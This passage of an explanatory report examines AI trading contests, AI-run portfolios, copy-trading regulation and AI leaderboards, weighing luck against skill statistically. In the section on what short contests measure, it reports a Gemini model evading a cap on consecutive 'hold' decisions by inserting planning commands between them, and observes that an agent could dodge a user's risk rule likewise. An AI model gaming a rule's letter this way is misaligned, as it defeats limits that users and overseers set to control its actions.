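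Together the models lost about a third of the money in two weeks, according to a Bloomberg report carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026). Only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. Grok 4.20, a new entrant, did best in the contest that showed models their rivals' results. It made 158 trades in that contest, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same instructions.

The two most successful models of the first season both did badly. Aigazine reports that shortly after the contests closed, Qwen3 Max had $5,953 and DeepSeek V3.1 had $5,940, losses of about 40%. Grok 4.20 led with $11,139. GPT-5.1, the successor to the model that had come last in October, was second with $8,912. These figures appear to be averages over the four contests.

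Two seasons are a weak test of whether skill lasts, especially since Nof1 changed the market, the instructions and the information the models received. But copiers face the same problem, because they have to choose a model by its past results and conditions may change.

In May 2026, Nof1 was still preparing a second full season that would give the models web search, more data and more reasoning time. Its founder, Jay Azhang, told Bloomberg that language models "can't really make money by themselves" and need a sophisticated system around them. Nof1 sells such a system to retail traders, so Azhang has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

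### How well random trading would have done

A trader with no skill could fairly easily have matched DeepSeek's best results. Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, simulated traders who traded the same coins at random, with similar leverage and a similar number of trades. About 10% of them did as well as the best model had by late October.

With six traders, the chance that at least one gets that lucky is much higher. If their results were independent, it would be:

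1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%

The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because the models traded the same six coins and their results were partly linked. Even so, DeepSeek's place at the top of the table on 27 October was little reason to think it was skilled. Ross concluded that the final results were also no better than random trading.

A leaderboard of AI traders will nearly always include a profitable model to copy, whether or not any of the models can trade well. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 trading contests between AI models, and at least one model made money in every contest, ThinkAdvisor reports. The median model made money in only two of them. If eight models each have an independent one-in-three chance of making a profit, there is a 96% chance that at least one will.

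The public contests could also miss the best AI traders. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, argues that anyone whose AI trading system starts to work will keep quiet about it. Publishing its trades would let others copy them and reduce the profits. If he is right, the systems customers find on public leaderboards will tend to be the weaker ones.

### The University of Hong Kong's currency test

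The University of Hong Kong ran a somewhat longer contest in 2026, described in HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026). Ten models, each with $100,000, traded for six weeks from April. They could trade the S&P index, precious metals and major currency pairs, such as the euro against the dollar. They received the same live data, tools and leverage settings, and the researchers did not tell them what strategy to use.

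Qwen gained 9.9%, the best result, and DeepSeek lost 15.1%, the worst. Kimi and Seed also did well, GPT and GLM roughly broke even, and Claude and MiniMax lost money. One passage of the university's announcement lists Kimi's return as the strongest instead, so the order at the top is uncertain.

Trading more often didn't lead to better results. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini each made more than 1,000 trades, while Qwen, Kimi and Seed each made between 500 and 800. DeepSeek and Gemini also used relatively high leverage and had larger falls. But trading less didn't guarantee success either, since Grok made only about 200 trades and was not among the models with the strongest returns.

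The trading results did not fully match the laboratory's earlier ranking of models by reasoning ability. HKU Business School takes this as evidence that ordinary benchmarks no longer assess AI models well enough. Those benchmarks may miss skills that trading requires, such as controlling risk, but the two rankings would also differ if the trading results were mostly luck.

Luck could easily produce a gap as large as the one between Qwen and DeepSeek. If ten traders have no skill and their results follow a normal distribution, the best and worst will be about 3.1 standard deviations apart on average. A gap of 25 percentage points then implies a standard deviation of about 8% over six weeks. Trading a currency pair whose price varies by 8% a year, at about three times leverage, would produce that standard deviation.

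Qwen's two wins are also weak evidence of skill. A version of Qwen had won Alpha Arena's first season, and in a contest with ten equally good entrants, the previous winner has a one-in-ten chance of winning again. Between those wins, Qwen3 Max lost about 40% in Nof1's stock contests. DeepSeek went from second in the first season to last in Hong Kong. The models had also changed by the time the university tested Qwen3.5 Plus and DeepSeek V3.2.

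### What a short contest can measure

A contest of a few weeks with one account per model can reveal the models' habits even when their profits are mostly luck, because each account may record thousands of decisions. Nof1 found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely bet on falling prices and that Qwen consistently took the largest positions. Qwen also reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest, but confidence appeared unrelated to results, so a copier who chose the most confident model would have learned little about its ability.

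In the tests, some models also misread data or got around rules. When Nof1 listed prices from newest to oldest, several models read them in the wrong order, even though the instructions stated the order. In another trial, Nof1 limited a smaller Gemini model to three "hold" decisions in a row. The model inserted a planning command between holds, which obeyed the rule but defeated its purpose. An AI agent could get around a user's rule about risk in the same way.

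A short contest is much worse at measuring skill. Suppose a trader has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1, which is a very good return for the risk taken. Over the 16 days of Alpha Arena's first season, the expected gain is only:

√(16/365) ≈ 0.21 standard deviations

If returns follow a normal distribution, the skilled trader has a 58% chance of beating the risk-free rate in that time, compared with 50% for an unskilled trader. Telling the two apart with a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting real skill would take almost eight years.

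Running 100 accounts per model at the same time would let Nof1 average out random differences in a model's answers, but not the effect of market conditions. If a model tends to bet on rising prices, most of its accounts will make money in a rising market and lose it in a falling one. The 32 results from the stock contests have the same weakness, because they all came from one short period. To find out whether a model has skill, researchers need results from many different periods.

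The contest also tested each model together with its instructions. In Nof1's early trials, the models traded so often that fees wiped out their small gains, so Nof1 rewrote the instructions to encourage fewer, larger trades. Someone who asks the same model in an ordinary app which coin to buy gets advice without those instructions, so the contest is weak evidence of how good that advice will be.

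### A longer test against similar shares

Asking a model how it would have traded in the past gives a longer record, but its training data may include what happened. For example, a model asked in 2026 what it would have bought in March 2020 has been trained on data that cover the crash. Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) avoided this problem in *AI Managed Household Portfolios* by collecting recommendations every day and waiting to see how they performed.

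The tests began in August 2025 with versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In some, the model had to pick a portfolio of shares that would beat a market index over a year, and in others it had to manage an existing portfolio. Over six months, the AI portfolios returned 1.75 percentage points more than the S&P 500, a statistically significant difference.

But the models had favoured particular kinds of shares, and an investor could have bought those without any help from AI. Carlin and colleagues therefore compared each share with a group of shares in companies of similar size, with a similar ratio of accounting value to market value and a similar return over the previous year:

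adjusted return = Σ weight in portfolio × (share's return − return of similar shares)

The advantage fell to 0.64 points, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Almost two-thirds of the original advantage had come from the kinds of shares the models chose.

The portfolios were also risky. On average, 41% of the money was in semiconductor companies. ChatGPT 5.0 put 18% to 20% into Nvidia alone, and Gemini typically chose only four or five stocks. When the researchers set no limit on risk, the portfolios had an average beta of 1.6, meaning they tended to rise or fall 1.6% for each 1% rise or fall in the market.

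Media attention strongly influenced which shares the models chose. The companies they recommended had appeared in almost ten times as many news articles as the average company. Since the models favoured the same large, much-discussed companies, people who asked different models could have ended up with similar portfolios, as with the shared mistakes described earlier.

Frequent trading would reduce the returns further. Claude replaced about 9% of its portfolio each day, compared with about 3% for ChatGPT 5.0. If trading costs 0.05% of the amount replaced, this would cost about 1.1% a year for Claude and about 0.4% for ChatGPT. These costs are low for an active trader, but over six months Claude's would cancel most of a 0.64-point advantage.

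### AI portfolios on Autopilot

The largest known sums invested by copying AI models are on Autopilot, the app that also offered a copy of Aschenbrenner's fund. A company called AI Finance Labs runs seven portfolios there named after models such as Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek. By July 2026, nearly 52,000 investors had put about $200 million into them, according to *Retail Investors Put $27 Million Into Claude Trading Portfolio After 19% Gain* (Sikder, 2026). The average was about $3,850 each.

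Autopilot connects to a customer's existing brokerage account and has the broker place the trades. The College Investor reports that the app features some portfolios and has categories such as "Top Performers", "Trending", "Popular" and "AI". Customers can therefore choose by past returns or by popularity, both of which attracted copiers elsewhere.

It is unclear how much control the AI models have over these portfolios. BeInCrypto's *Grok Outpaces Claude AI in Stock Trading With 60% Profit* (2026) says that Claude makes every decision in its portfolio without human override. Sikder says that AI Finance Labs' founder, the finance professor Alejandro Lopez-Lira, and his team set the strategy and risk limits, control the process and use Claude for research and ideas. If Sikder is right, the returns partly reflect the team's skill, and a customer who picks the portfolio because Claude ranks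 high on a leaderboard is also relying on people whose skill the leaderboard doesn't measure.

Sikder reported in September 2026 that the DeepSeek portfolio had gained 89.1% since its launch in February 2025. BeInCrypto put the Grok portfolio's gain over its first nine months at 59%, compared with 36% for the S&P 500, though it also gives a figure of 51.6% for Grok. The Grok portfolio was heavily invested in semiconductor and memory companies. The S&P 500 is therefore an easy benchmark, as it was in Carlin and colleagues' study, and a fund of chip stocks would be a fairer one.

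The portfolios started at different times, so their returns since launch can't be used to rank them. Even a comparison with the S&P 500 can change quickly. In May, about two months after its launch, the Claude portfolio had gained 2.6% while the index had gained 8.3%. By 4 August, the portfolio was up 19.0% and the index 12.2%. A customer who left in May because of the poor start would have missed a gain of about 16%.

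Neither Sikder nor BeInCrypto reports what the copiers earned, but the timing of deposits into the Claude portfolio suggests that many received much less than the advertised return. The portfolio's reported gain rose from 19.0% on 4 August to 31.1% on 4 September, a return of about 10% for that month. Over the same period, the money in it rose from about $27 million to $49.4 million. A 10% return would have brought the $27 million to only about $29.7 million, so customers must have added nearly $20 million more than they withdrew.

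If the $27 million was an early August figure, about 40% of the money in the portfolio on 4 September had therefore arrived within the previous month. Even if those customers joined at the start of that month and matched the portfolio's return, they could have gained at most about 10%, while the app showed a gain of 31.1%.

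## What platforms, ranking operators and regulators can change

Regulators and researchers have proposed many ways to make copy trading safer, but hardly anyone has tested them on real copiers. The best-supported changes are to the leaderboard itself, such as counting all of a leader's portfolios together. Operators of AI rankings already take some equivalent steps. Arena, for example, publishes margins of error and separate tables for different tasks. But it keeps the scores of unreleased models private, and none of the rankings described earlier measures whether users make better decisions.

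### IOSCO's five good practices

In May 2025, IOSCO set out five good practices for platforms that offer copy trading.

| What the platform should do | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Check whether the service needs a licence | Firms that manage money without permission |
| Monitor marketing, including leaders' own, and disclose leaders' pay where the law requires it | Misleading promises and hidden incentives |
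| Set up procedures for selecting and removing leaders | Unqualified leaders who seem to have the platform's approval |
| Regularly review leaders' conduct and copiers' results | Copiers who lose money while their leader looks successful |
| Assess conflicts of interest | Leaders or platforms that gain at copiers' expense |

The practices are guidance and leave a lot to the platform. IOSCO asks platforms to review copiers' results only for compliance with the law, not to publish them, although the review could reveal the gap between what leaders advertise and what copiers earn. It mentions qualifications, knowledge and complaints in its guidance on selecting leaders but sets no minimum standard. One respondent to the consultation wanted IOSCO to recommend specific checks, such as verifying a leader's trading history, but IOSCO decided that the report needed no change.

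Some platforms have gone further by using an algorithm to rate each leader's risk and disabling copying when the rating passes a threshold. This keeps copiers away from the most reckless leaders, but some regulators told IOSCO that platforms did not always oversee such controls effectively.

A platform may have little reason to remove a leader who trades too much. Some platforms set the prices at which their customers trade and earn much of their revenue from the spread, the gap between the buying and selling price. The more a leader trades, the more these platforms earn from the copiers.

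### When copying counts as managing money

European rules treat automatic copying as portfolio management, which requires a licence. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) coordinates the EU's national regulators. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Copy Trading* (2023) applies the rule even if the customer can reject individual trades. For example, if a platform gives customers ten minutes to cancel a trade but goes ahead when they do nothing, it is managing their money. This is still true if the customer sets a stop-loss or approves all future trades in advance.

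The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) takes the same view in the UK. A service does not count as portfolio management if the customer has to confirm each trade or sets exact conditions for it, such as the price at which to buy a particular share.

A firm that manages portfolios must check that the trades suit each customer's finances, goals and risk tolerance. This is difficult in copy trading because the leader chooses the trades without knowing the results of those checks. ESMA therefore expects the firm to choose the leaders, evaluate their trading and set limits on it.

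The briefing also states that platforms should not make past returns the most prominent part of a message to customers, and that any returns they show should cover the previous five years. A newer service can show a shorter record if it covers a complete 12 months. A leaderboard that ranks people by their return over the past 30 days, as TraderWagon's did, would fall well short of this standard.

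But this part of the briefing does not cover crypto-assets, where such leaderboards are common. ESMA's *Autotrading* (2025) applies the earlier guidance to crypto copy trading only to classify the service a firm provides. A crypto platform that copies trades automatically therefore counts as a portfolio manager, but ESMA has not told it to show five years of returns.

The briefing is not binding. According to TradeInformer's *ESMA is mad about copy trading*, most brokers lack the licence to manage portfolios and pay another firm to provide that part of the service. Customers may then have to deal with two companies when something goes wrong.

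### Whether leaders should have an adviser's duties

In the United States, leaders generally avoid the duties of an investment adviser because copiers' money stays in the copiers' own brokerage accounts. Guan, in *Copy Trading and the Rise of the Shadow Intermediary* (2026), argues that this is a technicality, because a leader whose every trade is automatically repeated in a copier's account is in effect managing that copier's money. Guan calls leaders who do this without a money manager's legal duties "shadow intermediaries".

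On the copying app dub, the adviser's legal duty to customers depends on the type of portfolio they copy, although the copying process is the same. In premium portfolios, a registered adviser owned by dub carries out the creator's trades and has a duty to act in customers' interests. It has no such role in portfolios created by ordinary users. Guan sees little difference in substance between the two. The adviser could still protect premium customers by blocking dangerous trades, but dub describes the adviser's role as carrying out the creator's strategy, not changing it.

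Guan proposes that leaders should register as advisers and act in their copiers' best interests. Regulators could instead treat each copied trade as a recommendation by the platform, which would bring it under an existing US rule for brokers. Guan would also ban pay based on trading volume and stop leaders from taking a share of profits. US law already limits profit-sharing by advisers mostly to wealthy clients. If leaders were still allowed a share of profits, Guan would make them bear some of the losses too, which would remove much of the incentive to gamble described earlier.

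There is some evidence that stricter duties improve advice. Guan cites research by Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, which found that brokers tended to sell better products when they had a duty to act in their clients' interests. But a leader with 1,000 copiers knows almost nothing about their savings and plans, which a broker can ask clients about. The platform is better placed to judge whether a strategy suits a particular customer, so it makes sense to give it the duty to check this, as ESMA does, and to make leaders responsible for being honest about their records and conflicts of interest.

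### What heavier rules would cost

Guan accepts that treating leaders as advisers would probably shrink the copy trading business considerably and might end it. Japan may be an example. Leaders there must register if they are paid for advice under a contract with the platform, and Japan's regulator told IOSCO that this is probably why copy trading is not widely available there. The only company offering it in Japan does not pay its leaders.

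The new duties would hurt small leaders most. Suppose, for example, that they cost each leader $20,000 a year. That is 6.7% of the $300,000 managed by a leader whose 200 copiers have committed $1,500 each, but less than 0.1% for a leader managing $30 million. The rules might therefore leave fewer leaders, each with more copiers, so one leader's mistake would affect more people.

Heavy rules could also take away some of the benefits of copy trading. Some regulators told IOSCO that copying usually costs less than hiring an adviser or portfolio manager and may let people use strategies they couldn't carry out themselves. One respondent to IOSCO's consultation thought its report overemphasized the risks.

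How much customers would lose under stricter rules depends on what they would do instead of copying. Guan thinks well-regulated copy trading could be better than actively managed funds, but considers copy trading in its current form worse than a low-cost index fund because it costs much more, is less transparent and is probably riskier. Someone who switched from copying to an index fund because of the rules would probably gain.

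Someone who moved to an unlicensed foreign platform would probably be worse off. Most regulators that told IOSCO about copy trading said a small number of firms offer it across borders, and a national regulator has no enforcement powers abroad. Many enforcement cases specific to copy trading involved fraud by unlicensed firms. Those firms already ignore the rules, so more rules for licensed platforms would not stop them.

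### Changing the copy trading leaderboard

Guan would require platforms to calculate a leader's performance across every portfolio the leader owns, which would stop leaders from betting both ways and advertising only the winning bet. The platform has to know which portfolios belong to the same person, so Guan would also stop leaders from using several pseudonyms.

Guan also suggests requiring leaders to keep a portfolio open for a minimum time. This would have had a large effect on TraderWagon, where the median portfolio lasted 2.9 days. Requiring a long record also reduces the role of luck, but slowly. With the 1% monthly spread of skill assumed earlier, skill accounts for 11% of the differences between traders' returns over 12 months and 38% over five years. Luck would therefore still account for most of the differences under ESMA's five-year standard.

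Requiring a minimum track record can also create a bias. If 1,000 leaders start trading and only 300 are still active a year later, a table of one-year records shows only those 300. The platform would also need to publish the closed portfolios, or at least report how many leaders failed.

More evidence supports ranking leaders by a risk-adjusted measure such as the Sharpe ratio, which gave better results than raw return in Dorfleitner and colleagues' comparison. Copiers tended to follow whichever ranking a site showed by default, so changing the default would probably change whom they copied. But leaders would then compete on the new measure, and some might choose strategies that make small, steady gains until they suffer a very large loss. Showing each leader's worst loss beside the ratio would help expose those strategies, though only after such a loss had occurred.

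A short delay before copying begins would give people time to reconsider at little cost. If a leader's expected advantage is 0.3% a month, a customer who commits $1,000 would lose about 10 cents on average by waiting one day. Making customers confirm every trade would be a stronger check, but it could be expensive with leaders who trade often, because prices may move before the customer responds.

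Warnings are easy to add, but there is little evidence that they work in copy trading. In December 2023, France's financial regulator ran a social media campaign about a man who "copied everything while understanding nothing". IOSCO describes the campaign but does not report any effect on copiers' behaviour. The Ontario experiment tested features that encourage copying, not warnings or delays. A platform could test warnings and delays by randomly assigning them to new customers and comparing what each group had earned after six months.

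### Helping copiers choose

Software could also help copiers choose better from the same list of leaders. Shen, Jiang and Zheng developed a machine-learning method that learns from copiers' past decisions while correcting for two biases that an ordinary program trained on those decisions could learn to repeat. One is herding, and the other is identity bias, which here means letting who a trader is influence the decision when it should be irrelevant.

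*Irrationality-Aware Human Machine Collaboration* reports that the method raised the win ratio by 49.0% compared with copiers' own decisions. It also beat the existing contraction method by 10.2%. Contraction generally uses an algorithm to remove some of the choices people have made.

If both figures are relative increases, most of the gain came from the existing technique:

1.490 / 1.102 ≈ 1.35

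Contraction alone would have raised the win ratio by about 35%, and correcting for the biases added the rest of the improvement. This suggests that a platform could help copiers considerably with a fairly standard algorithm.

But a win ratio ignores the size of gains and losses, so a higher one doesn't guarantee a higher return, as shown earlier. The tool could also direct many copiers to the same few leaders. A platform should therefore test it on total profit and on what happens when most customers use it.

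### Changes to AI rankings

Most of these remedies have a counterpart for AI rankings, and operators have adopted several of them.

| Change | Problem it addresses | Who already does it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared ranks when intervals overlap | Small gaps that may be due to luck | Arena, through its rank spread |
| Scores for every version tested | Developers that publish only their best result | Not Arena |
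| Separate rankings by task | Averages that hide weak subjects | Arena and Artificial Analysis |
| Failure rates beside averages | Averages that hide serious mistakes | Gray Swan, and Arena for some agent tasks |
| The exact model version and settings | Users who get a different model from the one tested | Arena |
| Results for users | Good answers that don't lead to good decisions | Researchers, in separate trials |

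Arena's rank spread gives readers the information they need, but the table still puts one model at the top. An operator could go further by giving the same rank to all the models it can't reliably separate and listing them in random order. The random order would also let it measure how much people's choices depend on position. But a dozen models might share first place, and a reader who wants a quick answer may go to a site that names one winner.

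Publishing the score of every tested version would address selective disclosure. The Decoder reports that the researchers who criticised Arena's private testing want all versions to stay visible, however badly they perform, and want Arena to explain why it removes models. Arena still keeps the scores of unreleased versions private. It normally collects at least 1,000 votes on each version, but the developer can withdraw a version before then.

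Arena says that fresh votes remove the luck from a released model's score, but how well they do so depends on how Arena counts them. In the earlier calculation, luck added about 4 points to the best of 20 versions. If Arena combined the 3,000 test votes with 3,000 new ones, the excess would fall to about 2 points. If it counted only the new votes, the excess would disappear. Either way, readers would not learn from the score that the developer had 20 attempts at finding out what voters like.

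Full publication might lead developers to stop testing experimental versions on Arena or to move the tests somewhere private. As a compromise, Arena could publish how many versions a developer tested and the range of their scores, without describing each one. Readers could then tell whether a high-scoring model was the developer's first attempt or the best of 20.

Failure rates are useful because two assistants with the same average score can carry very different risks. Suppose one assistant scores 8 out of 10 on every answer, while another gives perfect answers 80% of the time and worthless ones the other 20%. Both average 8, but the second would be a poor choice for someone who can't tell which answers are worthless. Arena's Alignment Index and its score for avoiding failed computer commands, both described earlier, cover some failures by agents.

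Ranking operators also have to identify exactly what they tested. Arena lists the "high" and "max" settings of Claude Opus 5.5 as separate entries, which matters because a user's app may run the model on a different setting. LMArena's 2024 policy required outside companies whose services were built on other developers' models to disclose those models and keep the services unchanged while they were listed. App makers would also need to show users the exact version and setting behind each answer, so that users can tell whether they are using the model that was ranked.

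Measuring users' results is the most valuable change and probably the most expensive. If about half of users make the right decision, reliably detecting a five-percentage-point difference between models takes roughly 1,550 people per model. Comparing ten models would take more than 15,000 people, and new models would appear before the trial ended. A ranking operator could instead test a few leading models once a year on a few common decisions, such as whether to see a doctor, and check whether its ordinary scores predict the results.

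### What the law requires of AI rankings

No law seems to deal specifically with how public leaderboards rank AI models, but general rules against misleading customers apply to companies that advertise a rank. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading claims about a product, including claims about its test results. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. The UK's advertising code requires companies to hold evidence for objective claims before they publish them. A developer could break these rules by advertising a first-place rank that a different version of its model earned, or one that its model lost months earlier.

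The EU directive also has rules on rankings. A website that lets consumers search for products from different sellers must explain the main factors that determine the order of the results and disclose when a seller has paid for a higher place. These rules were written for search results, so it is unclear whether they cover a fixed table of AI models. Even if they do, they would not necessarily require an operator to disclose private tests or income from developers for other services.

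Financial services face stricter rules. IOSCO notes that financial promotions in the UK must be fair, clear and not misleading. If an investment app advertised that it used the top-ranked AI model, customers might take the rank as evidence that the app would make them money, so the firm would probably need to explain what the ranking measured.

AI agents may also need authorisation. LeapRate's *FCA AI Agent Statement* (2026) reports that in November the FCA told developers to check whether their agents carry out regulated activities, which include payments and "facilitating or offering advice". Authorisation depends on what the agent does, so calling the business a technology provider doesn't exempt it. By the logic of the copy trading rules, an agent that buys shares without asking the customer each time would probably be carrying out portfolio management.

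The FCA plans no additional rules for AI and relies on existing ones. Under these, a bank's senior managers remain responsible for the AI models in their area, even those supplied by another company. The FCA also expects firms to back up disclaimers with practical safeguards. A bank that warns customers in small print that its agent may make mistakes, for example, would also need controls on what the agent can do.

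IOSCO's good practices do not directly cover brokers that sell AI-generated trading signals. IOSCO said it had not received enough evidence of harm or conflicts of interest to include these brokers, but it thinks the practices can still help regulators monitor them. Platforms that let customers copy AI-run portfolios could help show whether customers are being harmed by publishing what those customers actually earned.

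### Testing two assistants on past decisions

A user doesn't have to wait for better rankings. Someone who has kept records of past decisions can use them to compare two assistants:

1. Collect at least 20 decisions of the kind the assistant will help with, including some that went well and some that went badly.
2. Write each question using only the facts available at the time, and decide what will count as a right answer before asking.
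3. Put every question to both assistants in a new conversation, with memory and web search turned off, and note the exact model and settings.
4. Ask someone else to remove the assistants' names and mix up the answers, then mark them.
5. Count the cases in which only one assistant was right, and add up what each assistant's mistakes would have cost.

Suppose a landlord tests two assistants on 20 old disputes. Both are right about ten and wrong about two. Of the other eight, assistant A is right about seven and assistant B about one. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur with probability:

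2 × (1 + 8) / 2⁸ ≈ 7%

This is a reasonable basis for preferring A, but it doesn't prove that A is better. If the split were six to two, which would happen by chance 29% of the time, the landlord could sensibly choose the cheaper assistant.

Twenty decisions are enough to detect only large differences between assistants. As calculated earlier, telling 90% accuracy from 80% takes about 200 checked answers from each assistant. The test also works better for questions with a clear answer, such as whether a notice to a tenant was valid, than for decisions that depend on luck. An assistant that recommended a job at a company that later went bankrupt may still have given good advice.

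Some past decisions are hard to mark. For example, a landlord who settled a dispute never learned what a court would have decided. Leaving out all such cases could bias the test towards disputes that went to court, which may have been unusually difficult. A lawyer could judge the answers for some of the settled disputes.

The test also can't show how the user will behave when a new decision is urgent. People may leave out important facts, as they did in the Oxford medical trial, or accept a confident answer without checking it. Old records may contain other people's private information, which the user should remove before sharing the records with an assistant. The result applies only to the model and settings tested, so the user may want to keep the questions and repeat the test when the company replaces the model.
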